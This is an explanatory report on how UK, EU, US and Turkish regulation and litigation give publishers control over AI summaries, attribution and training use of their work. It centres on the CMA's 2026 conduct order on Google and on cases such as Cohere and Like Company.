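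Even if the *Gazette* has granted YouTube a clear licence, the council leader in its video has not, and it is the leader's words that a bad dub would change. The licence also doesn't make an error any less misleading to viewers. Creators who want protection against errors need a setting or a correction process, and at present each company decides whether to provide one:

| Product | Who decides | Default | Can the source refuse? | Label | How errors get corrected |
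|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries | Apple offers them, and the phone's owner chooses | Off for news until the owner selects it | No publisher setting announced | Italic text, and a warning at setup | The reader can open the original alerts. The publisher can complain to Apple |
| Google's AI headlines and summaries in Discover | Google, unless the site opts out | On | Yes, through Search Console since 2026 | AI notice, at launch hidden behind "See more" | No dedicated tool for correcting a headline announced |
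| Titles in Google Search | Google | Automated | No, a site can only state a preference | None in the AI test | The site edits its page and waits for Google to crawl it again |
| "Ask This Book" | Amazon | Always on | No | Readers open a separate question feature | Authors can't review or correct answers |
| YouTube's quality enhancements | YouTube, unless the creator opts out | YouTube may apply them automatically | Yes, for future uploads | Super Resolution appears in the quality menu | Viewers can reverse some changes. The creator's setting doesn't affect old videos |
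| YouTube's dubs | YouTube, unless the creator opts out | On | Yes, for the whole channel | "Auto-dubbed" in the description | The creator can review dubs first or remove them later |

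## What must Google offer publishers under the UK order?

In Britain, a CMA order that took effect on 3 December 2026 requires Google to let publishers withhold their work from its search engine's AI answers without a penalty in ordinary search results. Google's earlier controls forced publishers to choose between withholding their work and avoiding that penalty. Apple, Amazon and YouTube still decide for themselves whether a source can refuse their AI features.

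### What refusal used to cost

Until 2026, the surest way for the *Gazette* to keep an article out of AI Overviews was to leave Google Search altogether. It could block Googlebot or add a "noindex" tag, which keeps a page out of Google's index. A milder tag leaves the link in the results but removes the text beneath it:

```
<meta name="robots" content="nosnippet">
```

Google told the CMA that it doesn't use pages with the nosnippet tag to create AI Overviews. But the tag also removes the text under a link, which readers rely on to decide whether to click. The CMA cites an experiment that Google published in February 2019, in which showing less detail about publishers' pages, roughly as nosnippet does, cut their traffic by 45%. Google was then arguing for changes to a European copyright directive, so it had an interest in showing how much snippets were worth to publishers. The experiment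 also predates AI answers. But few newspapers could withstand even half that loss today.

A publisher could compromise by using "max-snippet", which limits the number of characters in an extract and also limits how much text AI Overviews can take directly from the page. This might make a misleading answer more likely. If the *Gazette* set the limit at 80 characters, there would be room for the council's vote to close the pool in March, but probably not for the survey that could still save it.

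Google-Extended was the only one of these controls that didn't hurt a site in search, since Google says it doesn't affect ranking. But it didn't keep a site out of AI Overviews.

### Why the CMA can give Google orders

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity and a position of strategic significance. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which are rules for that company alone. These must be proportionate and serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.

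The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. It proposed rules on publishers' work in January 2026 and imposed them on 3 June. They are the first conduct requirement it has imposed on any company, and they last until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes them.

The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA still extended the publisher controls to Gemini because it was concerned that Google could use its position in search to gain an advantage over other AI companies. The order binds only Google, so it gives the *Gazette* no rights against ChatGPT or Perplexity.

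### What publishers can refuse

The CMA's binding *Publisher CR Notice* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a potter with an online shop has the same rights under it as the BBC. Google must give all publishers effective controls over the use of their content for AI training and grounding, both inside and outside search.

Google can use its existing Google-Extended control for training, but the order widens what that control has to do. According to the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*, a site that disallows Google-Extended must also be able to keep its work out of the training and fine-tuning of the models behind AI search features. The *Gazette* would write the same two lines in robots.txt as before:

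```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

Google must let publishers withdraw individual directories and pages from grounding in search. The *Gazette* could withdraw its investigations and leave its event listings in AI answers, or withdraw only the pool story. The CMA expects more publishers to use a control like this, since many have some pages they need to keep there. Directory-level control was due on 3 December 2026, and page-level control is due three months later.

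Google must not get around a publisher's refusal by, for example, knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. But it may still take the same articles from open-source data sets whose makers obtained them legally. Many publishers objected that the legality of some of these data sets is contested. The CMA replied that anyone can use them. That may address the competition concern, but it doesn't help a publisher whose refusal everyone can now bypass. This gap matters more for training than for news answers, because a data set compiled months ago won't contain recent news.

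The order also forbids Google to penalise publishers for opting out, for example by ranking them lower, and publishers who opt out should keep their snippets. The ban depends on Google's purpose. Google must not use a ranking signal designed to push opted-out sites down, but the CMA accepts that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. If the *Gazette* drops three places after opting out, that alone won't prove a breach. Google may also advertise the benefits of staying in and negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls, so the paid deals that reportedly prevent publishers from opting out don't break this rule by themselves.

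Most of the order applies only to what Google shows people in the UK. An American newspaper can use it to control AI answers for British readers, because the CMA wanted every publisher competing for those readers to have the same options, wherever it was based. But the order gives the *Gazette* no right over what a reader in Spain sees. The ban on penalties is not limited to the UK. The CMA added it partly because publishers might fear that Google would rank them lower abroad if they opted out in Britain.

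### The duty to give credit

Google must take reasonable steps to give clear, accurate credit and a route to the original. In doing so, it must also take account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity", which leaves it plenty of room to decide how a credit looks and how many sources to name.

Google has to make an effort by taking "reasonable steps". If an AI Overview credits the *Herald* with the *Gazette*'s pool story, that one mistake doesn't put Google in breach as long as it has a sensible system for preventing such mistakes. The duty doesn't cover the Gemini assistant. The *Gazette* can withhold its articles from Gemini, but if it allows Gemini to use them, the order gives it no right to be named.

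If an answer invents a quotation from the council leader and links it to the *Gazette*, that looks like inaccurate attribution, so the attribution duty should cover it. The duty would be harder to apply if the answer named no source for the quotation. Google would still have to explain publicly how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its answers and how it handles errors, but the order sets no standard of accuracy.

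The CMA's January draft required "sufficient" attribution, and its notes referred to sources that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Many publishers wanted more, such as "prominent" credit or a minimum standard. Google argued that it is inherently difficult to tell which sources contributed significantly, and that it might end up showing dozens of irrelevant or unreliable ones. The CMA agreed that "significant contribution" was ambiguous and raised technical problems, and removed the term. It also moved the requirement for a clear route to the original article from the notes into the binding text.

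The final version therefore has a stricter requirement to link, but is less clear about which publishers must get a link. Under the draft, the *Gazette* could have argued that an answer about the pool was based mostly on its reporting. Now it has to argue that Google failed to take reasonable steps, even though only Google can see which pages the model received.

Google's published explanation should make this a little easier. It has to cover how Google identifies the work to credit, how it monitors the accuracy of those credits, and what publishers can do about inaccurate ones.

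### Requests that the CMA turned down

The CMA had proposed that Google publish measurements of how factual its AI answers are. Google said these would reveal sensitive information to competitors and wouldn't be useful to publishers, except bad actors trying to game its systems. The CMA dropped the proposal. It reasoned that AI answers can't always be completely accurate, that people couldn't compare services if only Google published its results, and that it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services.

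The last two reasons are weak from a publisher's point of view. The *Gazette* has to decide whether to stay in AI Overviews, so it needs to know how often they misreport its work, whether or not ChatGPT is worse. It is also hard to produce evidence about Google's relative accuracy when companies don't have to publish any. But a single error rate for all of Google's answers wouldn't have helped the *Gazette* much, because it could hide a much higher rate for local news.

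Some publishers also wanted a formal process for requesting corrections when Google misattributes their work. The CMA thought this would be too burdensome, because Google's index covers several billion websites and a significant share of their owners might complain. It pointed to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI answers, but acknowledged that publishers can't see the data these collect. A publisher that is still worried can withdraw the affected pages.

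Withdrawal is a poor substitute for correction because the *Gazette* would lose its link in the answer, and Google could still answer the question from other sites, perhaps with the same mistake. Google itself argued that page-level opt-outs wouldn't solve systematic problems with factuality. The CMA had a reasonable concern about volume, but it could have limited a complaints process to altered quotations and wrong credits, which are fairly quick to check against the article.

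Several publishers asked for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode. They feared that a single control would force sites to accept both, because AI Overviews are too prominent on the results page to give up. Google replied that people move between the two features while keeping the context of their search, so the features increasingly work as one product. The CMA thought separate controls could be effective, but decided that they might be more onerous and make the choice too complicated. An extra switch might confuse the potter, but it is unlikely to confuse a national newspaper.

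Other publishers said Google should have to get consent before using their work in AI products. They argued that publishers had let Google crawl their sites so that it could display and link to their pages, and that AI answers went beyond this. The CMA replied that its order concerns Google's market power, while the government is considering creators' control over AI separately. It didn't decide whether the publishers were right about consent. A site therefore stays in AI Overviews unless its owner opts out in Search Console.

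The CMA also declined to set payment terms for now. It had said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how the first measures worked. It imposed the order in June 2026, so the wait runs until June 2027, although it has promised to revisit the question sooner if necessary.

The case for acting sooner is that a right to refuse may give most publishers little bargaining power. The CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary* records one participant's warning that if a site opts out, Google could replace it with a competitor. This is a serious problem for a paper that covers the same national stories as everyone else. The *Gazette* has more bargaining power when it is the only paper at the council meeting, but it can lose that advantage once someone else rewrites its story.

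The order may also have to do more to limit the effects of Google's power than the CMA intended. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American technology policy centre, told the CMA that its proposed rules for Google as a whole were unlikely to bring new companies into the search market. KGI (2026) therefore considered the publisher rules an important way to limit those effects.

### Google's objections

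Google also objected to many of the rules that the CMA kept, as the CMA sets out in its final decision:

| Google's objection | The CMA's response |
|---|---|
| Page-level controls would require constant recrawling and give users an inconsistent experience | It saw no evidence of extra crawling, and Google already offers page-level tags for other purposes. Google later said it could build the control in nine months |
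| A control over fine-tuning could make ranking less accurate | Google can reduce this risk, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Google later said it didn't expect to need an additional control |
| Google already has an incentive to attribute work, so it needs no rule | Publishers need to be confident of credit, given Google's scale and how quickly its AI features change |
| Separate click data for AI Overviews and AI Mode would be volatile and misleading | Google may combine the features, but must separate them from the rest of search |
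| Publishers can already judge the quality of clicks with their own tools | They can't do so adequately unless Google labels visits from AI features |
| Transparency rules could expose how its products work | Google may withhold information that could significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but must tell the CMA. The risk that publishers will opt out is not a sufficient reason |
| Six-monthly reports and an outside audit would be a disproportionate burden | Reports become annual after the first year if the CMA is generally satisfied. It requires no initial independent audit |

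Google has a point about incentives, since a publisher it keeps misquoting can now leave. But the threat of leaving works best for publishers that Google would miss. Losing one local paper would do Google little harm, so the *Gazette* needs an attribution rule more than a large national newspaper does.

### Should Google use separate crawlers?

Many publishers wanted Google to go further and use one crawler for ordinary search and another for generative AI, so that a site could block the second on its own server. The BBC, DMG Media, the Guardian Media Group and Cloudflare were among those who preferred this to a setting inside Google. Publishers could then see each crawler's visits in their logs, and some thought this would give them more confidence that Google was following their wishes.

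The CMA concluded that separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective. Once Google's search crawler has collected an article, a publisher can't see whether Google passes the copy to an AI system. The CMA would have to monitor what Google does internally in either case.

The CMA chose controls over separate crawlers because it expected controls to cost much less. Google called separate crawlers an extreme remedy. Microsoft, whose Bingbot serves both search and Copilot, also told the CMA that they would be disproportionate. A couple of publishers replied that a second crawler wouldn't add much to the load on their servers, but the CMA pointed out that small costs add up across all the sites in Google's index.

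Some critics argued that Google already runs several crawlers. The CMA answered that these are far smaller. It cites figures for May 2025 in which Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling, Google's image crawler for 3.3%, and its other crawlers combined for 4.3%. These figures are a good reason to doubt that duplicating Googlebot would be cheap. The CMA also relied on Google's estimates of the cost, which critics disputed and outsiders can't fully check.

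The CMA is right that a second crawler couldn't guarantee compliance, but one would have given publishers some evidence of their own. Because the control is instead a setting inside Google, the *Gazette* can only look for its name in AI answers and otherwise rely on Google's reports and the CMA's inspections.

### The Search Console setting

Google began testing its new control on the day the CMA imposed the order. It appears in Search Console's settings under "Search generative AI", according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Owners can include or exclude their site, and exclusion covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover's AI features. Google says it won't use the choice as a ranking signal for other search results.

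Google first gave the setting to a group of British sites. Some site owners in the United States and other countries had it by early July (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026)), and Google extended it to all websites worldwide on 31 August. This went further than the order, which covers only answers shown in the UK. Running one system everywhere may have been easier for Google than treating British users separately.

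Search Engine Journal reported that the setting applied to a whole domain at launch, so a site like the *Gazette* could not keep its reporting out of AI answers without also keeping out its event listings.

A site gives up far less with this setting than with nosnippet, because it keeps its ordinary snippets. But news publishers may lose some visibility in Top Stories, Google's row of links to recent news. Google sometimes places this row inside an AI Overview, and John Shehata of the search analytics firm NewzDash expects that a site which opts out will probably lose its place there, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. He also found that the embedded row and the ordinary one didn't appear together, so the site might not appear in Top Stories at all for that search.

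Google hasn't confirmed this, and NewzDash didn't publish its sample sizes. If Shehata is right, the ban on penalties may not help, because it protects a site's position in search only outside the AI features. Google could make opting out more harmful to publishers by moving more of its ordinary links into AI Overviews. The CMA would then have to decide whether the control was still effective.

### What Google had done by the deadline

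Google offered a way to refuse grounding well before 3 December, but it was slower to provide data. The order requires it to show publishers how often their work appears in AI features, how many people click through, and the click-through rate (clicks divided by appearances). The reports Google launched in June covered appearances but not clicks (Google, 2026, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console*). Some publishers, including the *Daily Mail*, wanted the click data before they tested the opt-out (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*).

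A month before the deadline, Google still had no news about AI click reporting (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). It added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console's generative AI data on 1 December, two days before the deadline. It also announced groups of related searches and a measure of a site's share of AI appearances (Schwartz, 2026, *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*).

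Google said that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes about publishing strategy, found that this wasn't true of most of the websites he checked (*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, 2026). Between the two periods he compared, all of the websites appeared more often in AI search features, but click-through rates fell on most of them. He acknowledges that his websites aren't a fair sample. The two findings are compatible, since Google's statement implies that the other half of the sites don't have a higher rate.

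Neither finding is enough for a publisher to decide whether to opt out. Suppose the *Gazette* appears in 1,000 AI answers and gets 20 clicks. If it opts out, it loses those 20 clicks and benefits only if more than 20 extra people click its ordinary links. The reports can't show how many would because, as Wilson-Beales points out, they don't measure the traffic that AI has displaced. A publisher would have to opt out for a while and compare the results, and even then a busy news week could distort them.

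Google also had to provide directory-level control, labels for visits from AI features, and public explanations of its approach to attribution and factuality. The click data does not meet any of these requirements, and it is less clear whether Google met them on time.

Google's first compliance report is due on 3 January 2027. Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice*, the report must explain how Google complied from the first day, how it tested the controls and what it did about complaints. It must also include data on how many publishers use each control. A named officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to make sure the report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a version without confidential material, but has not set a date.

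Google must offer page-level control for grounding by 3 March 2027. The *Gazette* could then withdraw the pool story from AI answers while leaving the rest of its site in them. Google told the CMA that building this control would be damaging if the industry settled on a different standard. The CMA has agreed to reconsider the rules on directories and pages if such a standard emerges. The IETF's unfinished vocabulary would be an obvious candidate.

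## What do other laws give a source?

The British order binds only Google, and most of it covers only what people in the UK see. To control ChatGPT's answers, or Google's answers in Spain, a publisher has to rely on more general laws, most of which predate AI answers. Many of the current lawsuits won't help much, because they are about the training of language models, and a publisher could win one without gaining any say over answers. More than fifty such cases were before the courts by November 2025, according to *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025).

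| Legal ground | Does it reach training? | Does it reach AI answers? | Does it reach an invented quotation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American copyright law | Yes, unless the copying is fair use | Only if they copy the author's expression | No |
| EU text-and-data-mining reservation | Yes | At most the copying behind them | No |
| EU press publishers' right | Probably not | In some circumstances, which the EU's top court has yet to settle | No |
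| Trademark law | No | Yes, if they mislead readers about who wrote the text | Sometimes |
| Authors' moral rights | Rarely | Possibly | Possibly, depending on the country |
| Competition law | Yes | Yes, if a dominant company abuses its position | No |

### Why facts are free

Copyright protects an author's expression, meaning the words and their arrangement, but not facts. If the *Gazette* owned the fact that councillors voted 7 to 5, the *Herald* would need its permission to report the same vote. In 1991, the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in the names and numbers in its directory, however much work it had put into collecting them.

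This is bad for reporters, because finding the facts is often the most expensive part of their work. An assistant could answer "is the pool closing?" with one accurate sentence about the vote, the month and the survey. Few readers would then need the article, but the assistant would have taken nothing that the *Gazette* owns. Under American law, a summary that replaces the original infringes copyright only if it also copies protected expression. The lost readers matter later, if the AI company argues fair use, a defence that depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original.

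Novelists are better placed because they invented the events that a summary retells. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York let authors pursue a claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's summaries of their books, using George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* as an example. In April that year, he had dismissed a claim by a news organisation, the Center for Investigative Reporting, over bullet-point summaries of its articles because the summaries were too different from the originals.

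### The Cohere ruling

*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* has gone better for news publishers so far. Fourteen of them, including Condé Nast, Politico and the *Guardian*'s publisher, sued Cohere, a Canadian company whose Command models can use news pages to answer questions. Cohere argued that Command puts facts into new sentences, but in November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused its request to dismiss the part of the case about "substitutive summaries".

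The publishers had submitted 75 of Command's answers, alleging that 50 contained word-for-word copying and that the other 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. When an investigator typed "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter", Command allegedly produced eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* article with very minor changes. Cohere cited an earlier case to argue that copying about a fifth of an article is generally not enough to infringe. McMahon replied that a court can't decide infringement by counting words.

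Eight copied paragraphs are hardly a summary, so the *Gazette* can't infer much from this ruling about a three-sentence AI Overview. McMahon also had to assume at this stage that the publishers' allegations were true, and Cohere can still dispute them and argue fair use. Law360's *Advance Local Media LLC et al v. Cohere Inc* lists coverage of the case, and its newest entry is a report on this ruling. Decisions on training don't settle the matter either. In June 2025, a judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but the authors in that case hadn't alleged that Claude's answers copied their work.

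McMahon's ruling does help publishers with evidence. Cohere objected that the publishers' own investigators had written the prompts, but McMahon accepted the results because outsiders can't see what ordinary users receive. The *Gazette* could question an assistant about its own stories and save the replies. The publishers also pointed to their robots.txt files as a warning to Cohere, and McMahon counted this among the allegations that could show the company had reason to know about infringement.

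A robots.txt file has less legal force by itself. In December 2025, Judge Stein ruled in a case brought by PCMag's owner, Ziff Davis, that ignoring the file when crawling a site doesn't violate the American ban on circumventing technical protections. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025), this was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. But Stein let Ziff Davis continue with its claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe copyright.

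News organisations have also tried to protect the facts they report. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) describes how they accused OpenAI and Microsoft of unfair competition by misappropriation. This kind of claim goes back to a 1918 Supreme Court decision against a news agency that copied a rival's fresh reports. Judge Stein dismissed the news organisations' claim in April 2025 because he found that federal copyright law displaced it.

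### Europe's extra right for newspapers

Under Article 15 of a 2019 EU copyright directive, press publishers can refuse to let online services copy their publications or make them available to the public. The right lasts about two years and doesn't cover links or very short extracts. It belongs to the publisher, so a newspaper doesn't have to prove it holds the copyright in each article. Only publishers established in an EU country have the right, so the *Gazette*, a British paper, can't use it.

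Article 4 of the same directive contains the text-and-data-mining exception that publishers can opt out of with a signal such as TDMRep. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) quotes the directive's definition of mining as "any automated analytical technique" that generates information such as patterns and trends. Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, considers that training a language model generally falls within this exception, so a European publisher that wants to refuse training would need a valid opt-out.

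The reservation has much less effect on AI answers. Article 4 permits only copying, so it doesn't protect a company that shows readers an infringing summary, even if there is no reservation. If an answer merely repeats facts, a reservation doesn't make it illegal.

### The singer and the dolphins

Szpunar gave this advice on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court. It began with a Hungarian website's report in July 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts that the summary described a pool measuring 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. It also mentioned critics who feared that the dolphins would not adapt. None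 of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold up to 1,875 cubic metres, so the invented figures don't even fit together very well.)

The website's owner, Like Company, says that Google infringed its press publishers' right through such answers between June 2023 and May 2024. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises Szpunar's proposed test. Under this test, a chatbot may infringe the right if it obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by bypassing an effective technical barrier such as a paywall. It may also infringe if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original. Otherwise, it is free to report the facts.

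If an Irish newspaper had published the pool story on an open website, a chatbot could give the vote, the month and the survey without infringing the paper's right. The paper would have a much better case if the chatbot retold the article paragraph by paragraph, replacing some of the reporter's words with synonyms. Under Szpunar's version, unlike the American similarity test, it matters from the start whether the answer replaces the article, but both protect only expression.

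His emphasis on effective barriers may be a problem for publishers that rely on signals, because a company that merely ignores a robots.txt file may not have bypassed an effective measure. The Irish paper would have a stronger case with a paywall or a server block.

Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly consent to chatbot answers by leaving their articles open to everyone. He would also hold a chatbot's provider responsible, even though a user typed the question, if infringement is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

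Like Company may still lose, because Szpunar found that its dolphin example doesn't appear to meet his test. The right protects against copying, and the more of a summary Gemini invents, the less it has copied. A summary that badly misrepresents a newspaper may therefore carry less legal risk for Google than one that follows the article closely, which is a serious limitation for publishers worried about misattribution.

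In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticises the opinion's assumptions about the market. He counts 34, 18 of them without a source, and says no competition authority has found that publishers can bargain, which is the central assumption. His criticism doesn't show that Szpunar has misread the directive, but if Schrepel is right, a European publisher could win the right to refuse Google and still be unable to afford to use it.

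The judges have begun deliberating and don't have to follow Szpunar's advice. If they rule against Google, it could have to pay publishers for this use of their work (Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026)).

### Invented text under a real name

Trademark law is a better fit for invented text, because it protects readers from being misled about where something comes from. The publishers in the Cohere case applied it to answers that Command gave with retrieval turned off. When a user requested a particular article, Command often made up the whole text and presented it under the publisher's name. Cohere replied that it had used the names only to identify what the user had requested. The publishers answered that, by this logic, anyone could label a handbag "Chanel" even if Chanel hadn't made it.

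McMahon agreed with the publishers and let the claims proceed, calling this "a classic passing-off claim". Thompson Coburn's *Cited and Indicted* says her decision may be the first to hold that misattributed AI fabrications can create liability under American trademark law. As with the summaries, the publishers still have to prove what they allege.

Publishers have made similar claims against Perplexity. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued it in October 2024, alleging among other things that it had reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* article and added five after them that the paper never published. In its September 2025 complaint, Encyclopaedia Britannica also objects to incomplete extracts that appear beside its trademarks. If a court accepts Britannica's theory, it could cover some answers that omit context, such as one that attributes the March closure to the *Gazette* without mentioning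 the survey.

The *Gazette* would probably find it harder to win a case over a single false sentence than over a whole invented article. A reader who sees a fake article under the *Gazette*'s name may well think the paper wrote it. When an AI Overview makes one false claim and links to the paper, most readers know that Google's system wrote the sentence. They may wrongly believe that the *Gazette* reported the claim, but Google could argue that they aren't confused about whose product they are reading.

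Famous publishers can also sue for trademark dilution, which doesn't require them to show that readers were confused. Ziff Davis can proceed with a dilution claim over ChatGPT answers that carry its trademarks but contain none of its content. US federal law limits these claims to names that the general public widely recognises, so a local newspaper couldn't bring one.

### What individual authors can do

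Moral rights belong to authors, who can keep them even after selling their copyright. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, countries must let authors claim credit for their work and object to distortions that would harm their honour or reputation. National laws vary a great deal, so these rights may not help a reporter whose article an AI assistant has garbled. The United States has a specific moral rights statute only for certain works of visual art. In France, authors can't sign these rights away.

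British law excludes work made for newspapers and magazines from both rights. Its rule against distortion also doesn't cover translations of literary works, so a British novelist couldn't use it against a bad AI translation. Even where the rights apply, they protect a particular work, so an answer that uses only facts from an article may not contain enough of it to count as a distorted version.

A separate British right, which protects people wrongly named as the author of something, might help more. In 1998, the politician Alan Clark used it successfully against the *Evening Standard* over a spoof of his diaries. A *Gazette* columnist could try the same argument if an assistant invented a column and put her name on it. But an invented quotation may be too short to count as a literary work, and an answer that only one user sees may not count as reaching the public.

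American authors can also sue under a ban on removing information such as a writer's name from copies of a work. Judge Stein let Ziff Davis pursue such a claim against OpenAI. But publishers have used the ban mainly over copies that AI companies made for training. It is harder to apply to an AI answer that paraphrases an article without naming its author, because the paraphrase may not be a copy.

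### The European case against Google

Competition law restricts what a dominant company can demand in return for access to its service, including permission to use articles in AI answers. It does not give the *Gazette* ownership of the facts it reports.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google, case AT.40983, on 9 December 2025. In *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the Commission raises the concern that Google used publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment. It also suspects that publishers couldn't refuse without losing access to Google Search.

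The other half of the case concerns training. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train its models on them without payment, while YouTube bars rival AI developers from using the same videos. If the Commission ruled against Google on this point alone, the decision would not address AI answers or dubs.

Publishers have since added their own complaints. The European Publishers Council (2026) argued in February that Google is turning search from a service that refers readers to other sites into an "answer engine" that replaces publishers' journalism. In October, five French publishers' groups submitted evidence from the 22 July launch of AI Overviews in France (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

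Google's opt-out has since weakened part of the case, and the Commission is checking whether it gives publishers a realistic choice. In July 2026 it asked publishers in a questionnaire whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even if the Commission decides that the opt-out works, it still has to consider payment and what Google did before June. The investigation has no legal deadline.

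### American publishers have had less success

Chegg, which sells homework help, sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, the publisher of *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, followed in September. Both argued that Google had made them supply material for AI answers as a condition of appearing in search. Lawyers call this reciprocal dealing, where one company provides what another needs only if it gets something in return. Penske said about a fifth of the Google searches that linked to its sites showed an AI Overview.

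The court dismissed both suits, and both companies have appealed. Even if they win, they may find it easier to get compensation for the past than a new control over answers, because the opt-out now exists.

The American government also tried to get publishers a right to refuse. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department then proposed remedies that included letting publishers opt out of Google's AI training and AI answers without retaliation, much as the British order now does. Mehta left this out of the remedies he announced in September 2025. The proposal did not fit the case well, since the case concerned Google's deals with phone and browser makers, not its treatment of publishers.

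The CMA didn't face this difficulty, because it can impose rules on a designated company without first proving that the company broke the law. An American publisher can still use Google's opt-out, but Google offers it in the United States by choice and could withdraw it there.

### Turkey, France and Belgium

Turkey's competition authority has gone further than the European Commission. On 8 October 2026, its board ordered Google to let news publishers decide on AI use of their content without affecting their visibility or indexing elsewhere on Google. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, reports that Google must also treat publishers without discrimination and reflect the economic value of their content. The authority announced the order and a full investigation on 2 November.

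The demand about economic value is the most unusual part of the Turkish order, because the CMA has put off the question of payment until at least next year. The announcement sets no deadline and doesn't specify how Google should value an article or build the control. The order is also an interim measure, so it could change when the investigation ends.

In France, a press trade association asked the national competition authority in August 2026 to make Google pay publishers for AI Overviews (Stanciuc (2026), in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). The European case may hinder this request, because national authorities lose the power to apply EU competition rules to a practice once the Commission opens proceedings on it.

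Belgium already has a law under which publishers and online services negotiate over the use of press articles, but companies including Google and Meta are challenging it. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on 19 November that EU law allows such a system in principle. According to the Court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), he thinks a country may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out a fair price. He would also require that publishers remain able to refuse the use or allow it for free, and that neither side be forced to sign a contract.

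If the Court follows Szpunar in both cases, a Belgian newspaper could use Belgium's law, which isn't specific to AI, to negotiate over chatbot answers that reproduce its articles too closely. The newspaper would have little to negotiate over if the answers contained only facts, and Google could still decline to make a deal.

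## Do publishers withdraw when they can?

Very few publishers seem to withdraw. Since 31 August 2026, Google has let every website leave AI Overviews without losing its place in ordinary search results. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) found almost no departures in the first eleven weeks.

This is awkward for publishers and regulators, who had complained that Google required sites to supply content for its AI answers in order to be listed in search. Economists call this a tie. If the tie was keeping many sites in AI Overviews against their will, some should have left once Google removed it.

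### How to spot a site that has left

Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu had to infer withdrawals from Google's results pages. If the *Gazette* opts out, its pool story should keep its rank in the ordinary results but disappear from the AI Overview's listed sources.

Liu used archived American results pages for 129,057 Google search terms. For each term, Liu compared three pages with an AI Overview: the last two before 31 August and the first after it. The latest page dated from 19 November. Across these pages, 202,335 sites ranked in the top ten.

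Liu then sorted the sites by what their robots.txt files had refused before the change:

| Group | Sites |
|---|---|
| Blocked Google-Extended, Google's control over AI training | 14,638 |
| Blocked another AI crawler, such as GPTBot, but not Google-Extended | 7,251 |
| Blocked no AI crawler | 180,446 |

The sites in the first two groups had already refused AI where refusing didn't hurt them in search. They therefore seemed the most likely to leave AI Overviews once leaving wouldn't hurt them in search either.

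Liu could check the method against one confirmed case. Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search rankings, opted out from 1 to 29 September and published the results. Shortly before the opt-out, AI Overviews cited it on 6 of the 10 results pages where it ranked in the top ten. During the opt-out, they cited it on none of 7 such pages.

### Almost everyone stayed

For the first week, Liu used a separate database that records each site's 50 most recent citations in AI Overviews. If a busy site had left AI Overviews on 1 September, its latest citation would date from then. Of the 14,871 AI-blocking sites with a full record, more than 99.5% had a citation from 6 or 7 September, when the data end.

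The results pages show no mass withdrawal later either. Among sites that blocked Google-Extended and ranked on at least 20 pages, the share that AI Overviews never cited was 1.3% in early summer and 0.4% in August. It rose to 2.4% in September, but that was only eight sites, and six of them were cited again by November. Even the companies that sued Google over AI Overviews seem to have stayed in them. Before the change, Penske Media's sites appeared as sources on 38% of the pages where they ranked, compared with 43% in the last period.

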